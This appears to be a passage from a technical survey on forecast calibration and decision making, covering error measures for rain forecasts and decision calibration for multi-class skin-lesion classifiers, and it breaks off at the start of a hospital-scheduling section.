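In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call the two guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the average loss a user expects from the forecasts equals the average loss they incur, which is decision calibration for every user at once. No regrets means that the user could not have lowered their average loss by turning the same forecasts into actions in a different way.

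Write ℓ(a, y) for the loss from action a when the outcome is y, with y = 1 for rain and y = 0 for no rain. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss from action a is

(1 − p) × ℓ(a, 0) + p × ℓ(a, 1).

A user who treats the forecast as the true probability calculates this number for each available action and chooses the action, a*(p), with the lowest number.

Because the forecasts are calibrated, it rained on a fraction p of the days with forecast p. Someone who took action a on all these days lost ℓ(a, 1) on the rainy days and ℓ(a, 0) on the rest, so their average loss equals the expression above. This holds for every action, including a*(p), which proves the no-surprises property.

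The no-regrets property follows from the same fact. The expression is the true average loss on those days, and a*(p) minimizes it. Any rule that uses only the forecast assigns each forecast either one action or a random mixture of actions, which can do no better than the best action in the mixture. Such a rule cannot beat a*(p) on the days with any given forecast, so it cannot beat a*(p) overall.

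Every user can take a forecast at face value only if it is calibrated, as Foster and Vohra showed in the late 1990s. Suppose it rains on a fraction q of the days with forecast p, and q differs from p. A user whose threshold for acting lies between p and q takes the wrong action on those days, and would do better by reading the forecast as q.

The proof holds for any number of actions and losses of any size. It works because, for a yes/no event, the single number p determines the expected loss of every action. However, a user who also looks at the sky may do better than a*(p), and the uninformative forecaster who always announces 41.3% still satisfies both guarantees.

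### The same calibration error, different harm

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so a general standard also needs a measure of miscalibration. The ECE is a poor guide to how much miscalibration harms users, as the two users in the opening table showed. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an even simpler example. On half of the days the forecast is 0.4, and it rains on 20% of them. On the other half the forecast is 0.6, and it rains on 80%. Both forecasts are off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2.

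The table shows results for three users in the cost-loss model, who each either pay C for protection or risk losing L. Costs are daily averages in units of L. The last column shows what each user would have paid by acting on the true frequencies of 20% and 80%.

| C/L | Action at 0.4 | Action at 0.6 | Cost the user expects | Actual cost | Cost using true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Protect | Protect | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
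| 0.5 | Go without | Protect | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | Go without | Go without | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The user with C/L = 0.5 loses nothing, because the forecast of 0.4 and the observed frequency of 20% are both below the threshold, and the forecast of 0.6 and the observed frequency of 80% are both above it. The user with C/L = 0.3 protects every day, because both forecasts are above 0.3. On days with a forecast of 0.4, protection costs 0.3, while going without costs 0.2 on average. This user therefore loses 0.1 on half of the days, or 0.05 per day. The ECE is 0.2 for both users.

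The two guarantees also fail for different users. The user with C/L = 0.5 has no regrets but is pleasantly surprised, because they expected to pay 0.45 and paid 0.35. The user with C/L = 0.3 is not surprised, because protection costs 0.3 whether or not it rains, but they could have saved money. They would not notice this if they checked only that their costs matched their expectations.

### Calibration Decision Loss

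Hu and Wu propose to measure miscalibration by the harm it does. For one user, they compare the average loss from taking the forecasts at face value with the average loss from replacing each forecast by the frequency of rain that followed it. In the table, the differences are 0.05, 0 and 0.05. Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such difference across all decisions whose losses lie between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of actions. The range only sets the scale, since doubling all of a user's losses would double the difference.

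In the 0.4/0.6 example, the worst case is a user with three options, such as a party organiser who can hold the party outdoors, hold it indoors or cancel. The organiser loses 1 if an outdoor party gets rained on, 1 if an indoor party wastes a dry day, and slightly less than 0.4 by cancelling. An outdoor party has an expected loss of 0.4 at a forecast of 0.4, and an indoor party has the same expected loss at a forecast of 0.6, so the organiser cancels both times. But the actual average loss would have been only 0.2 for an outdoor party at the 0.4 forecast and for an indoor party at the 0.6 forecast. The organiser therefore loses almost 0.2 more than necessary per day, on average. This excess can't be larger than 0.2 for any decision with losses between 0 and 1, so the CDL is 0.2.

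CDL equals the largest swap regret, a concept from game theory, over all users. Swap regret is the most a user could have saved, in hindsight, by consistently replacing each action with another, such as going without protection on every day they had protected. For a particular user, it can be smaller than the loss that Hu and Wu measure. The user with C/L = 0.3 has no swap regret, because it rained on half of all days and never protecting would have cost 0.5. To save money, this user would have to treat the 0.4 days and the 0.6 days differently. The two quantities are equal for users who take a different action for every forecast, such as those who choose how much to bet, so their maximums over all users are also equal.

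Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

A small ECE therefore guarantees a small loss for everyone, but the upper and lower limits on that loss are far apart. Gopalan and Hu give an example near each limit. Suppose a forecaster says 50% every day and it rains on 51% of days, so the ECE is 0.01. A user who loses 1 for every wrong guess is indifferent between guessing "rain" and "dry". If they always guess "dry", they lose an average of 0.51 per day, compared with 0.49 if they always guess "rain", so the CDL is 0.02. Now suppose the forecasts are spread evenly over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and each is one percentage point too high. The ECE is again 0.01, but a user with one threshold takes the wrong action only when the forecast is within a point of that threshold. This happens on about 1% of days and each mistake adds very little loss, so the CDL is about 0.0001, which is 200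 times smaller than in the first example.

### Forecasting one day at a time

What a forecaster can achieve also depends on whether error is measured by ECE or CDL. Theorists study a forecaster who has no model of the weather and faces an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and chooses each day's outcome. If the forecaster follows a predictable rule, the adversary can keep the ECE at 0.5 or more by choosing rain whenever the forecast is 0.5 or less and sunshine whenever it is higher. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this by drawing each forecast at random from a suitable distribution. Over T days, their method reduces the expected ECE in proportion to T^(−1/3). Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can make it fall faster than T^(−0.472), and Dagan and colleagues have since improved both results.

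Hu and Wu give a method whose expected CDL falls in proportion to (log T)/√T and eventually drops below that limit for ECE. No method can do much better, because even fair coin flips produce chance deviations proportional to 1/√T.

An example with 10,000 days shows why this is possible. Suppose the forecaster uses each whole percentage from 1% to 100% on 100 days, and every forecast is off by ten points, a typical error for groups of that size. The ECE is 0.1. But only forecasts within ten points of 50% can lead a user with a threshold of 50% to the wrong action. Even if all of those err in the harmful direction, they add only 0.02 to the average daily loss of a user who loses 1 for each wrong guess. With a longer record, both the errors and the share of forecasts that matter to this user shrink, so the harm falls faster than the ECE.

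U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a lower standard. The U-calibration error is the most that any user with bounded losses could have reduced their loss by ignoring the forecasts and acting every day on the overall frequency of rain. It detects cases like the earlier user with an 8% threshold, who would have lost less by protecting every day. The error never exceeds the CDL, and a day-by-day forecaster can reduce it in proportion to 1/√T. But forecasts with zero U-calibration error can still be miscalibrated. In the 0.4/0.6 example, the error is zero because no user would have done better with a constant forecast of 50%, but the party organiser still loses almost 0.2 per day.

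### Why calibration error is hard to estimate

These calculations assume that the true frequency of rain after each forecast is known, but an evaluator has only a finite record, in which chance alone produces gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Even if the forecaster in the opening table had been perfectly calibrated, the record would typically have shown an ECE of about 0.03, compared with the actual 0.05.

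The problem is much worse when the forecasts can take any value. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No forecast occurs twice, so the observed frequency for each one is either 0 or 1. Every forecast appears to be off by at least a third, and the CDL calculated from the record is at least 1/9. A longer record does not help, because each new forecast also occurs only once.

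The usual remedy is binning, but the evaluator must choose how many bins to use. With m bins and T cases, rounding adds an error of about 1/m and chance adds about √(m/T). These errors balance when m is about T^(1/3), so the total error is proportional to T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, a thousand cases allow ten bins with an error of 0.1, and a million cases allow a hundred bins with an error of 0.01.

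Binning can also give arbitrary results. Gopalan and Hu describe two equally common kinds of day, one always dry and the other always wet. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. If the forecasts move very slightly, to just under 50% on dry days and just over 50% on wet days, the ECE jumps from 0 to almost 0.5. The binned ECE also jumps to almost 0.5 if the number of bins is even, because a boundary at 50% separates the two forecasts. If the number is odd, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the error stays close to 0.

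Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the jump can reflect real harm, so a good measure should not dismiss it as an artefact. In their example the event occurs 75% of the time, and the forecasts are just under 75% when it is going to occur and just over 75% when it is not. Because of this small difference, a user with a threshold of exactly 75% acts only when the event is not going to occur, and loses 0.375 on average. With a constant forecast of 75%, the same user would have lost about 0.19, and someone who understood what the two forecasts meant would have lost nothing.

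Rossellini and colleagues call a measure "testable" if an evaluator can estimate it reliably from data, and "actionable" if a small value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but not testable in general. They prove that, unless the inputs make the outcomes almost certain, any training method that guarantees a low ECE in all circumstances must draw most of its forecasts from a list of at most about n² values, where n is the number of training cases. Logistic regression can't provide this guarantee because its forecasts vary continuously. Earlier weather forecasters avoided the problem by using multiples of 10%.

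CDL has the same weakness as ECE. Bairaktari and colleagues show that if a measure calculated directly from the record always bounds the swap regret of users who take the forecasts at face value, it cannot also shrink to zero as a perfectly calibrated forecaster's record grows. Researchers have therefore looked for the compromise that gives up the least.

### Smooth calibration

One compromise is smooth calibration, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008. It multiplies each day's error, y − p, by a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and takes the average:

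smooth calibration error = the largest possible average of w(p) × (y − p).

With unrestricted weights, we could assign +1 to every forecast that was too low and −1 to every forecast that was too high, which would give the ECE. Smooth calibration allows only weights that change gradually: w(p) can differ by at most 0.01 between forecasts one percentage point apart. Errors of opposite sign at nearby forecasts then largely cancel, and tiny changes in the forecasts barely affect the result. The estimation error falls in proportion to 1/√T.

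Because of this cancellation, the smooth calibration error can also be small even when users lose a lot. In the 0.4/0.6 example, the weights at the two forecasts can differ by at most 0.2, which makes the smooth calibration error 0.02, a tenth of both the ECE and the party organiser's daily loss. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) constructs more extreme cases, in which the smooth calibration error is arbitrarily close to zero but a user loses 1 and would have lost 0 by interpreting the same forecasts differently.

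Users can solve this problem by adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them. If the smooth calibration error is s, noise of up to about √s in either direction keeps the avoidable loss to the order of √s. In the example with forecasts just above and just below 75%, the noise is much larger than the difference between the forecasts, so the user can no longer tell the two kinds of day apart. Their loss falls from 0.375 to about 0.19, as if the forecast had been 75% every day. However, √s can be much larger than s. When s is 0.01, the avoidable loss is only guaranteed to be of the order of 0.1.

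### Limiting the alternatives

No regrets compares a user's actions with every possible rule, including absurd ones such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Rossellini and colleagues ask what the user could realistically have done instead, so they compare those actions only with monotone rules, under which a higher forecast never makes a user less likely to take precautions. To calculate their measure, Cutoff Calibration Error, they add up the signed errors for all forecasts in an interval and divide by the total number of days. The measure is the largest absolute value this gives for any interval. In the 0.4/0.6 example it is 0.1, from an interval that contains only one of the two forecasts.

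If the Cutoff Calibration Error is δ, no monotone rule would have saved a user with a single threshold more than 2δ. The error also limits surprises, which are differences between a user's actual and expected costs. For a cost-loss user, the two can differ only on days without protection, when the forecast is between 0 and the user's threshold. In the table, the user with C/L = 0.5 paid 0.1 less than expected, which equals the error in that interval. Evaluators can therefore test for surprises much more easily than for missed savings.

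The estimation error for this measure falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, but the proven bound on it is loose. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 22/√n, which is 0.02 for a million cases and 0.22 for ten thousand.

Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study how far the list of alternative rules can be extended. They allow every decision with bounded losses, but restrict how a user could have adjusted the forecasts. The amount of data an evaluator needs depends on the variety of ways these adjustments can split the forecasts into those that end up above a threshold and those that end up below it. Monotone adjustments split them at a single point, so testing is easy. Testing remains feasible if the forecasts that end up above the threshold form several separate intervals, up to a fixed number, as they do under the strange umbrella rule.

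But if all gradual adjustments are allowed, no finite amount of data is enough. This is surprising because gradual weights make smooth calibration testable. A gradual adjustment, however, can cross a threshold any number of times by tiny amounts, which divides the forecasts in almost any way. Testing becomes possible again if the losses must also vary gradually with the forecast, so most of the difficulty comes from decisions with sharp thresholds.

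This work also supports isotonic regression, a common way of repairing forecasts. The method sorts the observed outcomes by forecast, then merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher forecasts have the lower frequency of rain, until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the repaired forecasts serve every user at least as well as any monotone adjustment designed for that user alone. A weather service can therefore make one correction for everybody without asking about their costs. Platt scaling, a popular alternative that fits a logistic curve, has no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which it leaves the forecasts miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

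### Rounding before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues object that considering only monotone rules misses some real errors. If forecasts are alternately too high and too low, the errors cancel within every wide interval, and only a non-monotone rule would exploit them. Their scheme keeps the full list of alternative rules, but has the user round the forecast and act on the rounded number as if it were the true probability.

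Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL) rounds each forecast at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with probabilities that leave the average unchanged. With m = 8, for example, a forecast of 0.4 becomes 0.375 four times out of five and 0.5 the rest of the time. SCDL then calculates the largest loss that miscalibration in the rounded forecasts causes any user with a single threshold, leaving out errors small enough to come from the rounding itself. A larger m reduces the rounding error but tends to increase the calculated loss, so SCDL sets m to the power of two that best balances them.

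If a user rounds in this way, their swap regret is at most four times the SCDL, however many actions they can choose from. The table compares the measures, following Bairaktari and colleagues.

| Measure | What a small value guarantees | How the estimation error falls with T cases |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | Little regret for users who take forecasts at face value | It does not fall |
| Smooth calibration error | Nothing at face value; little regret if users add noise | T^(−1/2), or T^(−1/4) for the square root that the guarantee needs |
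| Cutoff Calibration Error | Little regret compared with monotone rules | T^(−1/2) |
| Binned ECE | Little regret if users round first | T^(−1/3) |
| SCDL | Little regret if users round first | About T^(−1/2) × log T |

No measure with a full guarantee of this kind can do better than T^(−1/2), so SCDL is close to the limit. Its advantage over binned ECE is clearest in theory. Ignoring constants, SCDL's (log T)/√T is smaller than binned ECE's T^(−1/3) only beyond about 25 million cases. In Bairaktari and colleagues' experiments, however, SCDL varied less from sample to sample than the other measures in most settings. The guarantee can also be loose. In the 0.4/0.6 example, the SCDL of 1/16 guarantees that a user who rounds the forecasts has regret of at most 0.25, but even a user who takes the forecasts at face value can lose no more than 0.2.

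Rounding forecasts to fixed values works almost as well as rounding them randomly, except that a slight change in a forecast can make the measure jump. A weather service that publishes only a short list of probabilities therefore does the rounding for its users.

### What remains of the claim for yes/no events

A weather service with perfectly calibrated forecasts needs only one kind of calibration to serve every user who relies on the forecast alone and cares about their average loss. When calibration is approximate, a single measure can still limit the harm to all of these users if they are willing to round the forecast. In a 2025 survey, Gopalan and Hu list four properties one might want from a measure: useful guarantees for decisions, efficient estimation, stability under small changes, and an extension to outcomes with many classes or numerical values. They found no measure with all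 four, but they credit smooth calibration with the first three. SCDL now has those three as well, with a nearly optimal rate of estimation.

A limit on everyone's harm may still say little about one person's. Compare the 0.4/0.6 forecaster with another who says 49% every day in a place where it rains on 51% of days. The second has an ECE of 0.02 instead of 0.2, and a CDL of at most 0.04 instead of 0.2. But a user with C/L = 0.5 loses nothing through the first forecaster's miscalibration, whereas the second leads them to go unprotected every day at a cost of 0.51, when protection would have cost 0.50. (They should still prefer the first forecaster, whose better discrimination brings their cost down to 0.35.)

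People who know their own threshold can therefore do better than rely on a general measure. They can first check how often it rained on the days when they protected themselves and how often on the days when they did not. If the first frequency is above their threshold and the second is below it, they would not have saved money by reversing all their decisions to protect, all their decisions not to, or both. Estimating these two frequencies takes far less data than estimating a whole calibration curve. But the check can miss losses. The user with C/L = 0.3 passes it and still loses 0.05 per day, so it also helps to check how often it rained when the forecast was close to the threshold.

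## Skin-lesion diagnosis: calibration for a known set of actions

One kind of calibration can serve every user of a rain forecast because the forecast is a single number. A skin-lesion classifier instead takes an image and gives probabilities for seven diagnoses, some malignant, such as melanoma, and some harmless, such as ordinary moles. Its users choose from far fewer actions than there are possible forecasts. A doctor may only have to decide whether to remove the lesion, leave it alone or check it again in three months.

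### Why many classes make calibration expensive to check

Distribution calibration would let any clinic treat the seven probabilities as true, however it weighs the consequences of its decisions. But to check for it, an evaluator has to compare the probabilities with the actual diagnoses separately for every list of probabilities the model issues. If the model rounds to the nearest tenth, a yes/no forecast has 11 possible values. With seven diagnoses there are 8,008 possible forecasts, the number of ways to divide ten tenths among seven classes. Rounding to hundredths raises that to about 1.7 billion.

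An evaluator would need 800,800 images to see 100 lesions for each of the 8,008 forecasts. HAM10000, a public collection that researchers often use for this task, has about 10,000. A real model would issue only some of the possible forecasts, but it would issue many of those only once or twice.

*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proves that any test needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of classes, even if it only has to tell perfect distribution calibration from a large error. The proof compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, each lesion's diagnosis is a fresh random draw from its forecast, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In the second, a single draw for each forecast sets the diagnosis of every lesion with that forecast, so the forecasts are badly miscalibrated. An evaluator can't tell the two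 worlds apart until some forecast occurs twice. With N equally common forecasts, that takes about √N cases, and the number of clearly different forecasts grows exponentially with the number of classes.

### Cheaper standards and what they miss

Most practical work therefore uses weaker standards, which turn the seven-class problem into yes/no questions. Here, f_c(X) is the model's probability for diagnosis c.

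**Confidence calibration.** When the most likely diagnosis has probability p, it is correct for a fraction p of lesions:

P(Y = top class | top probability = p) = p.

**Top-label calibration** requires confidence calibration to hold separately for each diagnosis the model ranks first. A model that is overconfident about melanoma and underconfident about moles can therefore be confidence-calibrated without being top-label calibrated.

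**Class-wise calibration.** The probabilities for each diagnosis are calibrated on their own:

P(Y = c | f_c(X) = p) = p, for every diagnosis c.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 lesions the same forecast: 70% mole, 25% harmless keratosis and 5% melanoma. In fact 700 are moles, 100 are keratoses and 200 are melanomas. If no other lesions have a top probability of 70%, the model passes the confidence and top-label tests at that value, since "mole" is right 70% of the time. But the doctor's decision depends on how many of the other 30% are melanomas. Suppose the loss is 10 for leaving a melanoma and 1 for removing a harmless lesion. Under the forecast, the expected loss is 500 for leaving all the lesions (50 melanomas at 10 each) and 950 for removing them, so the doctor leaves them. The actual loss is 2,000, and removing them all would have reduced it to 800.

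Class-wise calibration would catch this error if no other forecasts offset it, because 20% of the lesions with a 5% melanoma forecast were melanomas. But it can still be insufficient for a doctor who needs to add probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues describe a model whose probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated, but whose probability for "cat or dog", the sum of the two, is not. The same can happen with two skin cancers. The table shows three equally common forecasts, with the true frequencies in brackets.

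| Group | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Mole | Keratosis | Either cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% (20%) | 10% (20%) | 40% (30%) | 40% (30%) | 20% (40%) |
| B | 10% (0%) | 40% (40%) | 10% (10%) | 40% (50%) | 50% (40%) |
| C | 40% (40%) | 10% (0%) | 40% (50%) | 10% (10%) | 50% (40%) |

The model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated for each of the four diagnoses. For example, groups A and B both have a 10% melanoma forecast, and their true rates of 20% and 0% average to 10%. But the forecast for the total probability of cancer is wrong in every group. It is 20% for some lesions and 50% for others, when the true risk is 40% for all of them.

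### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start from the users' decisions. The provider of the model names a set of loss functions, written 𝓛, for the users it intends to serve. The model is decision-calibrated for that set if

E[ℓ(δ(f(X)), Ŷ)] = E[ℓ(δ(f(X)), Y)]

for every loss ℓ in 𝓛 and every decision rule δ that is optimal for some loss in 𝓛 with the same actions. A decision rule turns a forecast into an action. Y is the true diagnosis, and Ŷ is an imaginary diagnosis drawn at random from the forecast. The left side is therefore the average loss that the forecasts lead the user to expect, and the right side is the average loss the user incurs.

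A user whose loss is in the set gets two guarantees, similar to those for rain forecasts but covering fewer users and fewer alternative rules. The first is accurate loss estimation, which means a hospital can calculate its average loss in advance from the forecasts alone. This is useful because hospitals often learn the true diagnosis late or never. The second is that the user cannot do better, on average, by switching to a rule that is optimal for a different loss in the set.

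The second promise follows from the definition in three steps. First, a clinic's actual loss under its own rule equals its expected loss under that rule. Second, this expected loss is no higher than the clinic's expected loss under another clinic's rule, because its own rule minimises expected loss. Third, the clinic's expected loss under the other clinic's rule equals its actual loss under that rule. The third step is why the definition pairs each loss with rules designed for other losses. If expected and actual losses can differ by up to ε, the clinic's own rule can be worse than the other clinic's rule by at most 2ε.

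The older standards turn out to be decision calibration for particular sets of losses:

| Standard | Users it serves |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Those who either name one diagnosis or answer "I don't know" at a fixed cost |
| Class-wise calibration | Those who declare one particular diagnosis present or absent, or abstain |
| Distribution calibration | Everyone, with any actions and any losses |

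A missed melanoma is worse than an unnecessary removal, but confidence calibration assumes that all wrong answers are equally bad, so the doctor in the first example isn't in the top row.

### Why fewer actions need less data

If a clinic can only remove a lesion or leave it, its decision rule sorts the forecasts into two groups, one for each action. The clinic's average loss depends only on how often each diagnosis occurs within each group. An evaluator can therefore compare average forecasts with actual frequencies in two large groups of lesions instead of 8,008 small ones.

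The provider doesn't know where each clinic will divide the forecasts, so it has to consider every possible division. But the divisions have a simple shape. The expected loss of an action is a weighted sum of the seven probabilities, so the boundary between two actions is always flat, like a straight line on a map. Zhao and colleagues show that decision calibration for all losses with K actions is equivalent to a small value of

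Σ_a ‖E[(Ŷ − Y) × 1(δ(f(X)) = a)]‖

for every division δ with flat boundaries. Here Y and Ŷ are lists with a 1 for the diagnosis and 0 elsewhere, and 1(…) selects the lesions that receive action a. The double bars measure the length of the resulting list of errors. Flat divisions are a limited family, so a sample that is large enough to estimate this sum for one of them is not much too small to estimate it for all of them at once. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of classes and 1/ε.

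For any one clinic, the result is as good as distribution calibration. The clinic can replace each forecast with the average of all the forecasts that lead to the same action. This leaves at most K different forecasts, which are distribution-calibrated and lead to the same actions as before. The provider's model can still issue thousands of different forecasts, because other clinics will group them differently.

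### How the recalibration algorithm works

The algorithm starts with a trained model, an allowed error ε and a set of lesions with known diagnoses, and repeats these steps:

1. Search for the flat division of the forecasts into K groups with the largest total error.
2. Stop if that error is at most ε.
3. In each group, subtract the average forecast from the actual frequencies of the diagnoses.
4. Add this difference to every forecast in the group, adjust the result if necessary so that it remains a valid set of probabilities, and return to step 1.

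In the table of three groups, the two-way division with the largest error separates A from B and C. A clinic would make the same division if it removed lesions with a cancer risk above 30%, which is the right threshold if a missed cancer counts as a loss of 7 and an unnecessary removal as a loss of 3. This clinic expects an average loss of 1.47 per lesion, but the actual average is 2.13.

Group A's forecasts for the two cancers are each ten points too low, so the algorithm raises them to 20% each and lowers those for the two harmless conditions to 30% each. In groups B and C together, the forecasts for each cancer are five points too high on average, so the algorithm lowers them by five points and raises those for the harmless conditions by five. All three groups now have a total cancer forecast of 40%. The clinic removes every lesion, and its expected and actual losses are both 1.8. Some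 errors for individual diagnoses remain in B and C, and later rounds would reduce them.

Every round lowers the squared error of the forecasts, which can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must stop. It takes at most a number of rounds proportional to K/ε². Requiring that squared error not get worse also rules out the useless solution of giving every patient the same average probabilities.

Step 1 is the hard part because each lesion falls entirely on one side of a boundary. Moving the boundary slightly often leaves every lesion in the same group, which gives a computer no information about which way to search. Zhao and colleagues therefore use soft boundaries, where each lesion belongs partly to every group and lesions near a boundary are split most evenly. Standard gradient methods can then search for the worst division.

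### The experiments

For the skin-lesion experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 neural network on HAM10000 images to about 90% accuracy. They set aside roughly 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for the final test. They first applied temperature scaling, which makes every forecast more or less extreme by a common factor. They then applied either decision calibration or Dirichlet calibration, an existing method that fits a more flexible correction to the full list of probabilities.

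The first case was a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment, with a high loss for untreated malignant lesions and a moderate loss for unnecessary treatment. Before decision calibration, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the loss it would have expected. Afterwards, the two almost matched.

They also generated 500 random loss functions with three actions each and measured the gap between expected and actual loss. Decision calibration reduced both the average and the largest gap more than Dirichlet calibration did, and took about five rounds. Accuracy rose by 0.40% and squared error fell by 0.010. Results were similar with two and five actions, although the algorithm began to overfit the recalibration images sooner with five actions.

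The second experiment used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks that other researchers had already trained. The researchers used 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing, and varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. Decision calibration narrowed the gap throughout, but with 1,000 classes the benefit was smaller, and the algorithm needed more rounds and overfitted more easily. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 classes but deteriorated much faster as the number grew. On average, decision calibration raised accuracy by 0.30% and lowered squared error by 0.00173. It also helped when the test images were corrupted and the recalibration images were not.

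These results are stronger evidence for accurate loss estimation than for better decisions. In the skin-lesion experiment, the users' actual losses fell only slightly. Random loss functions are also a broad but unrealistic test, since no hospital would assign losses to diagnoses at random.

### The search for the worst division

The algorithm's guarantee assumes that step 1 finds the worst division. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this reliably in time polynomial in the number of classes, even with only two actions. A polynomial-time algorithm can't even be sure of finding a division with a tiny error when one with a large error exists. The task is as hard as finding a flat boundary that separates two kinds of points better than chance when many of the points have the wrong label. A modest amount of data is enough to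 determine the worst division, but computing it may take too long. The soft-boundary search is a heuristic, so it may miss a large error.

The result is about how running time grows, so it doesn't rule out a thorough search when there are seven diagnoses.

Gopalan and colleagues offer projected smooth calibration as an alternative. It guarantees that the total probability of any group of diagnoses, such as "any cancer", is close to a perfectly calibrated forecast. Like smooth calibration for rain, it replaces sharp boundaries with gradual weights and has the same weakness for users with sharp thresholds. The time needed to check it grows as k^(O(1/α)), where k is the number of classes and α is the allowed error. This is polynomial in k for any fixed α, but the exponent rises quickly as α shrinks. Ignoring constants, an allowed error of 0.1 means about k^10 steps, or 280 million for seven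 classes and 10^30 for a thousand.

With seven diagnoses, an evaluator can check such totals more directly. There are only 63 ways to split the diagnoses into two groups, so the evaluator can test each split as an ordinary yes/no forecast.

A provider that knows exactly what its user's losses are can avoid the search. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposes a test for one specified user, called utility calibration. The test sorts cases by the user's expected benefit and finds the range of expected benefits with the largest total discrepancy between expected and actual benefit. This extends the Cutoff Calibration Error from yes/no events to many classes, and the estimation error falls about as fast as in the yes/no case, however many classes there are. Finding the worst user in a large family remains intractable in general, but for some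 useful families, one data set of moderate size is enough to test any individual user.

Even for a single user, a good result can hide errors that offset each other. Suppose the harm from an untreated melanoma is 10 and the harm from an untreated basal cell carcinoma is 2. If the model forecasts a 10% chance of each, the expected harm of leaving the lesion is 1.2. If the true rates are 5% and 35%, the expected harm is still 1.2, even though the model is wrong about both the overall risk of cancer and the mix of cancers. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) arranges the diagnoses in a tree, measures how much each branch, such as "malignant or benign" and "which cancer", contributes to the error, and corrects only the branches that are wrong.

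### Losses that are not simple averages

With a fixed list of diagnoses, the expected loss of an action is the average of its losses under each diagnosis, weighted by how probable each diagnosis is. When the outcome is a quantity and the model predicts only its average, that prediction may not be enough to calculate the expected loss. For example, a sure loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing have the same average, but a cautious investor would prefer the sure loss.

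*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends decision calibration to such cases. The model predicts the averages of additional features of the outcome, such as its square, and the user's loss becomes a weighted sum of these features. Some families of losses need a huge number of features, or even infinitely many. If users always take the action that looks best, the number of examples needed to check decision calibration grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of features.

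The requirement disappears if users choose partly at random instead of always taking the action with the lowest estimated loss. In Tang and colleagues' model, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(−β × estimated loss), so users choose nearly equal actions about equally often and clearly worse ones rarely. The number of cases needed then depends on the number of actions and the allowed error ε, but not on the number of features. Choosing this way adds a loss of up to (log K + 1)/β for K actions, which is about 0.04 with three actions, losses between 0 and 1 and β = 50. The method also needs less data than a finite-sample version of Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, in proportion to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε⁶.

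### Users outside the set

A clinic whose loss is not in the provider's set gets neither promise, and recalibration for other users can make its decisions worse. Suppose the provider stops after one round of the algorithm on the three groups, because its set contains only the loss of the clinic that removes lesions. A second clinic refers patients to a melanoma surgeon when the same model puts their risk of melanoma above 38%. The original forecast for group C was 40%, which was correct, and the clinic would have referred these patients. The recalibrated forecast is 35%, so it doesn't refer them. If the set had included all two-action losses, the algorithm would have continued, and with a small enough ε it would have repaired this error.

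In an experiment on ImageNet, Hegazy and colleagues found a similar conflict between users. Vector Scaling, which adjusts each class separately, gave the best results for users who care how high the model ranks the true class, but the worst of all the recalibration methods for users who assign a fixed value to each class. The best method also differed between standard measures. In the table, lower is better in every column, and the Brier score measures squared error. "Patching" is a correction algorithm similar to the one above, aimed at a particular set of users.

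| Method | Top-class error | Class-wise error (× 10⁻⁴) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0945 | 2.47 | 0.225 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.0138 | 1.35 | 0.213 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0317 | 1.12 | 0.228 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0212 | 1.50 | 0.216 |
| Vector Scaling | 0.0346 | 1.55 | 0.227 |
| Patching | 0.0111 | 1.56 | 0.216 |

Each column has a different winner. *What is Your Metric Telling You?* reports the same pattern for other definitions of calibration, with many common recalibration methods improving some measures but not others. It also reports that measures based only on the predicted class do not detect errors that matter in practice.

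Zhao and colleagues stress that their guarantee covers a clinic's average loss over many patients, and that a doctor cannot extend it to an individual patient. The losses in the set also depend only on the diagnosis and the action, so they cannot reflect that an unnecessary operation may be much more dangerous for a frail patient than for a healthy one.

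## Hospital scheduling: when correct intervals still mislead decisions

A skin-lesion classifier has seven possible outcomes, but a patient's length of stay can take any value, so a forecast of it is a probability distribution. A hospital may need only one number from that distribution. For example, someone deciding whether to book an elective operation in five days needs the probability that a current patient will have left by then.

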